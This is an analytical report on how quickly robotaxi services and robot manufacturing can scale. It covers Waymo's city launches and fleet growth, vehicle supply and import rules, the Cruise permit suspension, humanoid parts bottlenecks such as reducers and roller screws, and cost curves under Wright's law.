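Waymo's first visible step in Denver was to announce its arrival on 2 September 2025. It called the first stage an exploratory phase (The Colorado Sun, 2025), and a Jaguar with a human driver was on the streets the next day. Later the cars drove themselves with an employee behind the wheel. In July 2026 Waymo began carrying its own staff with nobody in the driver's seat, at first in a few neighbourhoods (The Colorado Sun, 2026). It admitted the first members of the public on 1 September, according to *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026). Waymo usually adds freeways and airports later and tests them separately.

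### How long Waymo's launches have taken

The table gives the earliest dated step in five cities and the months from there to the first public riders.

| City | Earliest dated step | First public riders | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Testing announced, March 2023 | March 2025 or earlier | Up to 24 |
| Miami | Launch plan announced, December 2024 | January 2026 | 13 |
| Dallas | Launch plan announced, July 2025 | February 2026 | 7 |
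| Denver | First car on the streets, September 2025 | September 2026 | 12 |
| San Diego | Cars with drivers, by July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 or more |

The announcement dates come from Waymo's own posts, but survey driving can start before an announcement, as it seems to have done in San Diego. Vigil (2026), in *Waymo nearly ready to launch driverless service in San Diego*, reported on 8 July 2026 that Waymo's cars had been driving around the city with people at the wheel for more than a year. Yet when Waymo announced San Diego as a future market in November 2025, eWeek's *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas* said that mapping and testing would begin soon. Counting from the announcement would give ten months instead of 14 or more. Dallas's seven months may be too short for the same reason.

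Launches have become faster since Austin, but the table shows no steady decline in launch times after that. Denver opened later than planned. Waymo had first aimed for early 2026, and Westword notes that the company recalled about 3,800 vehicles twice in the meantime, the first time after a car entered a flooded road. Waymo was also introducing a new vehicle, the Ojai van. It brought the vans to Denver along with Jaguars, months before the vans ran without a driver anywhere, and used them to carry employees there the next summer. Waymo probably spent some of the twelve months on the van and its software, and would not have to repeat that work in the next city.

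The longest visible step was driving with a person behind the wheel, which lasted about ten months in Denver and more than a year in San Diego. The employee-only phase lasted less than two months in each city. Mapping took place while a person was still behind the wheel, alongside testing and hiring. Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, reports that Waymo had been collecting 3D data on Denver's streets and testing its cars there since September 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how many weeks mapping and testing each took.

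Permits can also determine when service starts. Aere (2026) reported in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* that final approval for San Diego came on 21 August, eleven days before the first public rides. Seattle is a clearer case. Waymo announced it on the same day as Denver, after years of driving in the area, but said it was still working to create a path to autonomous operation there. Seattle was not among the 14 cities open a year later.

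Waymo can take months to open a city to everyone after carrying its first riders there. *From the road* (2026), a series of company posts, says that Waymo admitted nearly 150,000 people from a waiting list in Dallas before opening to the public on 4 August, about six months after the first riders. The same step took only six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. The cars were already carrying passengers during the wait, so the delay had little to do with the basic map. A shortage of cars, chargers or staff seems more likely, though Waymo may also have wanted to limit the consequences of early mistakes.

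Waymo can open several cities a year, even if each launch takes a year, because it prepares them at the same time. It served five metropolitan areas in September 2025 and 14 a year later, adding nine in the time it took to prepare Denver. In July it moved Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa towards driverless operation together. The number of cities it can prepare at once depends on trained staff, test cars and depots.

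### Driving without an HD map

A car without an HD map has to work out the lanes, the rules and its own position from live sensor data, usually with help from an ordinary navigation map. The operator saves the cost of surveying and updating, and in principle the car could drive in any city that allowed it. But the car loses advance information about the road around the corner, and a second source to check its sensors against when a lorry hides a sign or snow covers the lane markings.

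Some systems build a temporary map as they drive. A neural network turns the latest camera or lidar data into a map of lane lines and crosswalks, a task Wijaya and colleagues call online HD map construction. The same kind of network can produce a first draft of a permanent map for people to correct, so progress in map-free driving also makes conventional mapping cheaper.

Tesla is the main company trying to run robotaxis without HD maps. Wayve, a British company that also does not use them, announced plans with Uber in 2025 for driverless trials in London. Neither company has a long record of operating without a safety driver. In mid-February 2026, weeks after Tesla's first rides without a monitor, newmobility.news still described Tesla's Austin pilot as relying on supervision. Tesla has too few unsupervised miles to show whether driving without HD maps makes its cars less safe.

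Tesla also prepared for its Austin launch by limiting where its cars would drive, and Musk said beforehand that the service would stay within the parts of the city Tesla considered safest. A map-free operator still has to test its cars locally, find depots and obtain permits, and the mapping it skips may not take long.

Waymo's argument for maps has changed as its AI has improved. It now describes the map as another input, like a sensor, that helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads. It also uses maps to jump-start validation, the process of showing that the cars are safe enough to run without a driver. Better AI might therefore let a car drive well without a map before the operator could prove it was safe. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it has spent years building its maps, but regulators are also likely to want proof of safety.

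Whether a self-driving system uses maps is a separate question from whether it is end-to-end, meaning that one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, though the two are often confused. An end-to-end system can take a map as an input, and a system made of separate modules can do without one. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai criticised rivals' growing reliance on end-to-end systems, pointing out that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. His criticism concerns how the software makes decisions, not whether it uses maps.

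### Whether mapping still sets the pace

Waymo now seems to do mapping in parallel with other tasks, and mapping is probably not the slowest of them. After Waymo opened two large cities in about half a year, Electrek wrote that HD maps had proved much less of a hurdle than Musk predicted. Waymo's expansions within its existing cities are better evidence, because the cars, depots and staff are already there. On 27 October 2026, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas over the following week, about five times the area it served in Dallas in September. It must have mapped and tested those streets beforehand, while also opening new cities.

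Local testing is more likely than mapping to set the pace in a new city, and better software could shorten it. A company with few cars and no mapping team would have a harder time than Waymo, since it would have to build the mapping tools as well as the maps. Even for Waymo, some launches will take much longer than a year. It has begun preparing to launch in Toronto and hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028, although a few cars could survey the city's streets in weeks.

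## Factories and parts: how fast the machines can be built

Tesla (2026) built 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, or about 5,000 a day. At that rate, it would take four days to build the 20,000 vehicles Waymo wants in its fleet by the end of 2027. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, and robotaxis will not strain that capacity for a long time. An operator can still run short of vehicles, because it needs a car that suits its sensors, a production line to convert it into a robotaxi, and sometimes permission to import it.

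### Waymo's plant in Mesa

Waymo buys finished cars and adds its own equipment at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, which it runs with the car-parts maker Magna. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) gives the plant's size as 239,000 square feet and its eventual capacity as "tens of thousands" of cars a year. That capacity is plausible, because Denain and Rivière find that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot, which would be 24,000 a year in a building of that size. The Mesa workers also have less to do, since they only fit out finished cars. A car for the Phoenix fleet can pick up its first passenger within half an hour of leaving the plant.

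Actual output has been much lower. In May 2025 Waymo had just over 1,500 cars and planned to equip more than 2,000 further Jaguars by the end of 2026. It seems to have finished them by September 2026, when it had roughly 3,800 cars, about 300 of them Ojai vans. That is about 125 Jaguars a month. The fleet then grew by roughly 275 vehicles a month to reach the 4,488 in the November recall. To reach its 2027 target, Waymo has to add nearly 1,200 a month.

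The supply of base vehicles did not limit how fast Waymo could build its Jaguar robotaxis. The last Jaguars reached Waymo in early 2025, and some of them must have waited more than a year for their self-driving equipment. Waymo may have chosen that pace to match its expansion into new cities, so the delay doesn't prove that the assembly line was slow.

Waymo's Ojai vans have followed the same pattern. Anderson (2026), in *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet*, cites a Forbes count of more than 3,200 vans imported since 2024, more than 2,600 of them in the first seven months of 2026. If all of the fleet's growth since August came from Ojais, about 1,000 were in the fleet by November and more than 2,000 had been imported but were not yet carrying riders. Some of those were probably in testing, and others may have been waiting for the line, for a depot or for a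 city to open. Anderson says the split is unknown.

Stumpf reports that Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. About 3,500 Jaguars and the 5,100 vans Waymo planned to import would total 8,600, enough to meet that target. But Waymo would have to put some 3,500 cars into service in little more than a month, which would take about a year at its autumn pace.

The tariff has made Waymo's vans more expensive but has not capped how many it buys. Duty on a van declared at $38,000 is $48,000, which brings its cost on arrival to about $86,500. The duty explains most of the $67,000 left over in Morgan Stanley's estimate for a complete Ojai. According to 凤凰网's *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026), people in the industry had expected the tariff to hold Waymo to 1,000 vans at most. Duty on another 15,500 vans would come to about $750 million, which Waymo can afford. DiMauro reports that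 Waymo will put part of the $5 billion it recently borrowed toward the fleet, and at Morgan Stanley's $125,000 each, 15,500 cars would cost $1.9 billion in total.

### Permission to import the van

The US connected-vehicle rule could stop Waymo's supply of vans, which the tariff has not done. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule in January 2025 on the grounds that China or Russia could force companies to share data from cars on American roads or give remote access to them. The rule covers vehicles under 10,001 pounds and takes effect in phases, according to BIS's *Connected Vehicles*.

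A rule from the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bars manufacturers controlled by Chinese or Russian owners from selling connected vehicles in the United States from model year 2027, even if the manufacturer is based in another country. The rule also bans Chinese and Russian automated-driving and connectivity software from the same model year. The ban on connectivity hardware, such as the modem that links a car to a mobile network, begins with model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts without a model year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*. BIS has since added some exceptions, including a planned registry of approved suppliers whose products carmakers could use without asking for permission each time, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations* explains.

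Zeekr belongs to the Chinese group Geely, so the Ojai looks like the sort of car the rule is meant to keep out. 凤凰网 reports that the vans arrive without self-driving or connectivity systems, and that Waymo and Magna install American-designed systems in Mesa. The van is therefore arguably not yet a connected vehicle when Zeekr sells it. 凤凰网 also claims that the rule exempts contracts signed before 2030, but the published schedule depends on model years, not contract dates, so the first explanation is more convincing. Waymo supported the rule and said in January 2025 that it did not expect it to affect its use of the Zeekr, according to techyes' *Waymo says its China-made, next-gen vehicle platform is still a go*.

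Even if Waymo's reading is right, Congress could end the supply by changing the law. Commentators such as Fix (2026), in *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, were pressing regulators to explain the exception a month before negotiators agreed on their wider ban. If the ban stopped the vans at the end of 2026, Waymo would have about 8,600 cars and would need 11,400 others to reach its target. The obvious substitute is the Ioniq 5, which Hyundai builds in Georgia and which Waymo chose in 2024 as another vehicle for its sixth-generation equipment. The Ojai began driverless operation 18 months after Waymo presented that equipment. Switching to the Ioniq 5 should be quicker because the equipment now exists, but even a six-month delay would put the 2027 target out of reach.

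### Tesla's idle line and Pony AI's partners

Tesla is building robotaxis faster than it deploys them, the opposite of what the infrastructure claim predicts. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists installed capacity of more than 125,000 a year at its Texas factory for the Cybercab, a two-seat car designed as a robotaxi, with a warning that installed capacity is not the same as the production rate. The car is quick to build, and BGR's *Tesla Cybercabs Are Facing An Unexpected Limitation That's Slowing Down Production* (2026) reports that it needs between a fifth and a tenth as many final-assembly stations as a Model Y. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said in November that production was "currently outpacing our deployments", and the company doesn't run the line every day.

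Tesla does not publish Cybercab output separately. It made 7,004 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the third quarter, a category that also includes the Cybertruck. Even if all of them had been Cybercabs, the line would have run at 22% of capacity.

BGR blames state and city regulations for the slow deployment. Federal regulators are involved too. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). In July the agency was considering whether to drop its steering-wheel requirements for driverless vehicles (Huang, 2026, *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*). The software may be slowing deployment just as much. Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about two million driverless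 miles by the end of September, so the company has its own reasons to add cars slowly. Either way, more factory capacity would not put more Cybercabs on the road now.

Tesla is adding capacity anyway. Revell (2026), in *Tesla to wind down Cybertruck production at Texas factory next year*, reports that Tesla will stop making the Cybertruck by mid-2027 to make room for more Cybercabs. This may reflect weak Cybertruck sales as much as confidence in the Cybercab. Tesla said in July that battery packs were the main limit on output across its cars, so Cybercab production could reach a physical limit later if deployment speeds up.

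Pony AI has no car factory. Toyota and the Chinese carmakers GAC and BAIC supply its vehicles, and each could build far more than Pony AI wants. To meet its fleet target for the end of 2026, Pony AI would need to add about 240 cars a month. The table compares Pony AI with the two American companies and assumes that "tens of thousands" at Mesa means 20,000.

| | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab | Pony AI |
|---|---|---|---|
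| Recent pace | About 275 cars a month | At most 2,300 a month | About 240 a month (planned) |
| Stated capacity | "Tens of thousands" a year, once Mesa is fully running | More than 125,000 a year | None given |
| Time to add 10,000 cars at recent pace | 3 years | At least 4 months | 3.5 years |
| Time at stated capacity | 6 months | 1 month | Unknown |

### Robot output in 2025

Robotaxi companies can adapt a mass-produced car, but humanoid makers have no such starting point, so the supply of factories and parts could matter much more to them. Denain and Rivière's study is the most thorough attempt to measure that supply. Their full estimates of output in 2025 and how long it was taking to double also cover quadrupeds and drones.

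| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots | About 33 million | 42 months |

The quadruped trend seems more reliable than the humanoid one. Buyers already use quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese manufacturers charge over 90% less for them than the American pioneer Boston Dynamics. The cheapest now cost about $1,600. Robotic arms have been a mature product for decades, but their sales picked up again in the 2010s as Chinese factories expanded, so a slow trend can speed up when a large new group of buyers appears.

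### What wars did to production

Robots have never had a demand shock (a sudden, large rise in demand) on the scale that would follow if they became able to do most manual work, so Denain and Rivière looked at wars. For each case, they compared how fast annual output grew before and after the shock. A multiplier of 2 means that output doubled each year. The last column divides the multiplier after the shock by the one before it.

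| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small pilot-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

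They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. Applying it to robots takes one more step, because a yearly multiplier has to become a doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly multiplier)

Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, so it grows 2.3-fold a year. A speed-up of 1.4 would raise annual growth to 3.2-fold, doubling output about every 7 months, and a speed-up of 2.2 would raise it to 5-fold, doubling output about every 5 months. Denain and Rivière put the resulting doubling time at 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

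The few cases differ a lot. Synthetic rubber production sped up the most because there was almost no industry before the war, and building one still took four years and huge amounts of government money. Ukrainian drone makers reached more than two million drones a year from small workshops, but a drone has few precision parts. Wartime governments could order carmakers to build tanks. Robot makers could not compel their suppliers in this way, though they might have more money, since a machine that replaces a worker is worth a great deal to private buyers. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, and Denain and Rivière leave open whether the cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

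### Factories for ten million humanoids

Robot output cannot rise much above its trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, which supports Denain and Rivière's estimate of six to nine months in China. They assume unlimited funding for that estimate and put the usual time at 10 to 12 months.

Western manufacturers could retrofit existing car plants instead of spending two years or more building new ones. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American plant can change its whole assembly line in six to ten months, and give Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville as an example. Tesla is attempting something similar with humanoids at its factory in Fremont, California, where it has removed the Model S and Model X lines and is installing the first lines for its Optimus robot. The first Optimus robots will collect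 training data, so a finished line will not mean the robots are ready for paid work.

To estimate the space needed to build ten million humanoids a year, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, the factory of the American manufacturer Agility Robotics. It covers 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, against a target of 10,000. Assuming that it reaches only 60% of that target, they get about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, close to the figure for car factories. Ten million robots a year would then need about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. The similar figure for car factories makes the estimate more believable than RoboFab alone would, since Agility has never come near its target.

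Denain and Rivière expect 40,000 construction workers to be enough to build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to be enough to run them. Their staffing range looks too low. Agility plans 500 staff at RoboFab, and the same number of staff per square foot across 110 million square feet would mean nearly 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière note that this is above their range, and they expect larger factories to need fewer people per square foot. But Tesla's Texas plant has employed about 20,000 people in recent years, and 20 plants like it would need 400,000. Even 800,000 workers would be under 1% of China's manufacturing workforce, but they would be about 6% of the US manufacturing workforce, and recruiting them there could take longer than retrofitting the buildings.

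### The reducer ceiling

An electric motor is light and efficient when it spins fast, but a robot's joint has to turn slowly with high torque (twisting force). A reducer is the gearbox between them. If a motor turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute, a reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns the joint at 30 revolutions a minute and multiplies the motor's torque by almost 100, with some lost to friction.

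Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot. For the two scarcest types of reducer:

3 million planetary reducers ÷ 6 per humanoid = 500,000 humanoids a year

2 million cycloidal reducers ÷ 4 per humanoid = 500,000 humanoids a year

The table gives their ceilings for the parts that come closest to running out.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
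|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Ball screws or lead screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

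Humanoid makers would need to double their 2025 output almost five times to reach 500,000 robots. At one doubling every six months, that would take about two and a half years.

The true ceiling is lower, because the calculation assumes humanoids get every reducer in the world, and factories already use many of them in robotic arms. If half of the 570,000 arms made in 2025 were heavy ones with four cycloidal reducers each, they would use 1.14 million of the two million reducers. The rest would be enough for only about 215,000 humanoids. Humanoid makers might outbid the arm makers, but that would only move the shortage to other factories.

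The ceiling also depends on the robot's design. Denain and Rivière's reference robot is fairly cheap and has simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that if much of the industry copied it, each robot could need three times as many reducers. That would cut the ceiling to about 170,000 if the same suppliers had to make them all. But finger reducers are much smaller than those in a hip or knee, so a shortage might appear first among the makers of tiny gears. Robots that move boxes in a warehouse don't need such hands.

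Suppliers will also make more reducers. Denain and Rivière treat a doubling of output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 as a reasonable minimum, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock. They point out that reducers need tolerances of micrometres, whereas chips need nanometres, and that reducer factories don't require clean rooms. Chinese firms have entered the market with lower margins than the established Japanese firms, and many are in the same industrial district as their customers.

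### How the parts work, and why grinding is slow

A planetary reducer has a small central gear, called the sun, surrounded by several planet gears. The planets mesh with both the sun and the teeth on the inside of a fixed outer ring. When the motor turns the sun, the planets roll around the ring, and the frame that holds them drives the joint. The reduction ratio is one plus the number of ring teeth divided by the number of sun teeth, so a ring with 80 teeth and a sun with 20 give 5 to 1. Because several planets share the load, this type is strong for its size, which suits it to a robot's thighs.

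In a strain wave reducer, an oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup and bends it outwards, pressing teeth on the cup into a rigid ring. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth. A cup with 200 teeth gives a reduction of 100 to 1 in a single stage. The cup bends twice with every turn, or 360,000 times an hour at 3,000 revolutions a minute, so even a tiny flaw in the steel can grow into a crack. A cycloidal reducer uses an off-centre shaft to make a lobed disc wobble inside a ring of pins. The disc has one lobe fewer than there are pins and advances by one lobe per turn of the shaft. Many lobes touch the pins at once, which helps the joint survive shocks.

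All three types need very little play between their moving surfaces. One arcminute of play (a sixtieth of a degree) in the shoulder can put a hand 70 centimetres away out of place by 0.2 millimetres, and 15 arcminutes can put it out by 3 millimetres, enough to miss a screw hole.

A planetary roller screw turns rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers sit between a central screw and a nut, and as the screw turns, they roll around it and the nut slides along. If one turn moves the nut by 5 millimetres, a motor with 2 newton-metres of torque produces about 2,000 newtons, enough to lift 200 kilograms, even after a fifth of its work is lost to friction. A ball screw uses steel balls instead of rollers, and each ball touches the thread at a tiny point. Rollers touch the thread in many more places, so a roller screw carries much heavier loads than a ball screw of the same size.

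Manufacturers usually cut gears and threads while the steel is soft and then harden them in a furnace, which warps them slightly. The most accurate parts then need grinding to correct the warping, because the steel is now too hard for most cutting tools. The grinding wheel removes the steel in thin passes because friction heats it, and too much heat softens or cracks the surface. The wheel also wears, so the machine has to reshape it regularly. Roller screws are especially slow to grind because the screw, the nut and every roller need accurate threads. The wheel for the nut must be small enough to fit inside it, and the rollers must match closely because a slightly thicker one takes most of the load.

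Suppose grinding one complete roller screw takes three machine-hours, a robot has 14 of them, and a machine runs 6,000 hours a year. One machine could then supply about 140 robots a year, and a million robots would need about 7,000 machines. To expand, a supplier has to order grinding machines and train people to set them up, which takes longer than getting the steel. Some suppliers roll or cut the threads instead, which is much faster but normally less accurate.

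### Why others name a different part

Analysts who follow Tesla's Optimus often call the planetary roller screw the scarcest part, although it ranks well behind reducers on Denain and Rivière's list. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of robot. A designer can drive a knee with a motor and either a reducer or a screw, and Optimus uses screws in many of its joints. If a robot used three times as many roller screws as the reference design, the ceiling set by roller screws would fall from 1.5 million robots to 500,000, the same as for reducers. There is also little public data on how many roller screws the world makes, and Denain and Rivière say their output figures for such parts are probably too low.

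Fraunhofer IPA names flexible hands as the biggest bottleneck, but it is concerned with whether the hands are good enough. Making more of them would not help if they wore out in a month. Fixing this would take a better design, and for some tasks better software, whereas a shortage of reducers can be fixed by installing more machines to make them.

The Next Web's case for rare earth magnets as the bottleneck depends more on politics than on quantity. If a humanoid's motors contain 3 kilograms of magnets, a million robots need 3,000 tonnes, and the world makes more than 200,000 tonnes a year, so reducers would run out long before magnets did. But China dominates the processing and can cut off a particular country overnight. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and Musk said that month that the restrictions had affected Optimus.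 A manufacturer in Shenzhen doesn't face this limit, but a magnet shortage could hold back an American one as soon as next month, even though the world has plenty. Similarly, a new law could cut off Waymo's supply of vans while Zeekr still has room to build them.

### Wright's law

Machines usually become cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the pattern he had found in aeroplane production, now known as Wright's law. It holds that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles:

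cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − share saved per doubling)ⁿ

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and assumes that its cost falls 20% each time production doubles, as with solar panels. The robot would cost $80,000 after one doubling, $64,000 after two, and about $10,700 after ten, when production has grown roughly a thousandfold.

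The result depends heavily on the saving per doubling, which Todd says ranges from 5% to 40% across industries. At 5%, the robot would still cost about $60,000 after the same ten doublings, too much for many jobs. At 40%, it would cost about $600, which is hard to believe because the battery, motors and metal alone would cost more. Nobody knows yet where humanoids fall in this range, and early prices are a poor guide because some manufacturers sell below cost to win customers.

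If manufacturers have built 20,000 humanoids so far, ten doublings would bring the total to about 20 million. The present supply of reducers limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year, so reaching that total would take 40 years. Reaching it in ten would take an average of two million a year. The price can therefore fall that far within a decade only if suppliers make several times as many reducers or designers learn to build robots with fewer of them.

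## Robotaxi rollouts from 2016 to 2026: what was holding them back

Robotaxi companies have run short of different things at different times, so the history of their fleets is a partial test of the claim that physical infrastructure limits how fast self-driving vehicles spread. In the early years, carmakers offered far more cars than anyone could use, which suggests that vehicles and depots did not always limit fleet growth.

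### 2016 to 2022: cars on offer, software not ready

In August 2016 Ford said it would have large numbers of cars without steering wheels working for a ride service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. General Motors said in November 2017 that it planned to launch robotaxis in dense cities in 2019, and Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million on the road in 2020.

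General Motors came closest to meeting its target date, but its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco about three years late, in February 2022. By then Lyft had sold its self-driving division, and Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed that October. Tesla gave its first rides without a monitor in January 2026.

In March 2018 Waymo announced a deal to buy up to 20,000 Jaguar I-Paces, and two months later one for up to 62,000 Chrysler Pacifica minivans. It said the Jaguars could provide about a million trips a day. That is 50 trips per car, roughly three times what its cars make now.

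Waymo's two deals were for up to 82,000 vehicles, but it took very few. Its whole fleet was about 600 vehicles in 2020. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same improperly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. The recall that followed covered 444 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a filing with the federal car-safety regulator. That was about 0.5% of the maximum in the two deals.

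Waymo could have got enough minivans, since Chrysler was selling more than 100,000 Pacificas a year in the United States. It didn't depend on chargers either, because its Pacificas were plug-in hybrids that could run on petrol. Waymo also had permission to go further than it did. In late 2018 California gave it a permit to test empty cars on public roads (Billington, 2018, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*), but it did not carry its own staff without a driver in San Francisco until March 2022. In Arizona, where the state imposed few conditions, it opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, but only in about 50 square miles of suburban Phoenix.

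That leaves the software, and the testing Waymo needed to trust it, as the best explanation. Hardware prices probably contributed, since a company that loses money on every car has little reason to buy thousands. But Waymo raised more than $5 billion from outside investors in 2020 and 2021 and could have paid for a much larger fleet if the cars had been ready to drive in more places.

### 2023: Cruise loses its permits

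By the summer of 2023 Cruise and Waymo were running driverless cars in San Francisco. On 10 August the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Waymo had applied eight months earlier, in December 2022.

Cruise soon lost its permission. After one of its cars collided with a fire engine that month, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, asked it to halve its active fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, citing the danger to the public and saying that the company had misrepresented what its technology could do safely. The suspension covered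 both deployment and testing without a human operator, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere.

Cruise's robotaxi service did not stop for lack of physical infrastructure. Its active fleet went from about 400 cars to none within days, while it still had the cars, chargers, depots and staff. It recalled 950 cars in November 2023, more than twice as many as it had been running, and General Motors could have built more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

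It is less clear whether to blame the software or the regulator. The car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. Better software would have prevented the worst of the injury, but not the dispute over what Cruise told officials. Waymo kept its permits in the same city under the same regulators, so California had not simply turned against robotaxis.

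### 2024 to 2026: Waymo's fleet, rides and cities

Waymo rarely publishes the size of its fleet, but its recalls are a good record because most of them covered every car able to drive without a human. NHTSA (2024) listed 672 vehicles in June 2024, which ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* described as the entire fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 vehicles for November 2024, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 for November 2025.

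The counts also show how quickly the fleet was doubling. It grew from 672 to 1,212 cars in five months, for example, a doubling time of six months. The table adds the number of cities open to riders and the weekly rides that Waymo announced around each date. Waymo gave the rides as round numbers it had passed, so the rides per car are approximate. The fleet size for February 2026 is an estimate based on the counts before and after it.

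| Date | Driverless cars | Doubling time since last count | Paid rides a week | Rides per car per day | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 444 | – | – | – | 2 |
| June 2024 | 672 | 9 months | 50,000 | 11 | 3 |
| November 2024 | 1,212 | 6 months | 150,000 | 18 | 3 |
| May 2025 | About 1,500 | 20 months | 250,000 | 24 | 4 |
| November 2025 | 3,067 | 6 months | – | – | 5 |
| February 2026 | About 3,400 | – | 400,000 | 17 | 6 |
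| May 2026 | 3,871 | 19 months | – | – | Up to 11 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 28 months | 500,000 | 16 | 15 |

The May 2025 fleet size comes from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025), and the February 2026 ride figure comes from Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the May 2026 count, which leaves out the newer Ojai vans. Including them would make growth since May 2026 even slower.

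### Finished cars in early 2025

Waymo's cars were busiest when the fleet was growing slowly. Between November 2024 and May 2025, Waymo added only about 300 cars, and rides per car rose from 18 a day to about 24. This rise is to be expected when cars are scarce and riders want more trips than the fleet can easily provide.

Waymo announced its conversion plant in Mesa in May 2025. Its fleet then doubled in less than six months, as workers there and elsewhere turned stored Jaguars into robotaxis at about 270 a month. By February 2026, rides per car had fallen back to about 17. This is the best evidence in Waymo's history for the claim that physical infrastructure limited its growth. The software also improved during 2025, but even before the new cars arrived it was good enough to keep each car busier than it was afterward.

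The fleet has grown more slowly since then. By May 2026 Waymo had 3,871 cars with its older equipment, so it had nearly run out of Jaguars, earlier than the September estimate of about 3,800 cars in total had implied. From May to November it added only about 100 vehicles a month. Rides per car stayed level or fell during this period, but they should have risen, as they did in early 2025, if finished cars had still been scarce across the country. New cities may have pulled down the average, because a small fleet spends more time driving to riders.

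Limits on local charging or staff, or caution about the first months of service, are plausible explanations for the small fleets in new cities such as Denver and Tampa. A national shortage of cars cannot explain them, because Waymo could have moved some of its cars there from Los Angeles.

### How much approvals mattered

To carry paying passengers in each new part of California, Waymo needed approval from the DMV and then from the Public Utilities Commission. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the approval dates.

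| What Waymo asked for | DMV approval | Filed with the commission | Commission approval | Wait after filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco | – | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 8 months |
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 6 weeks |
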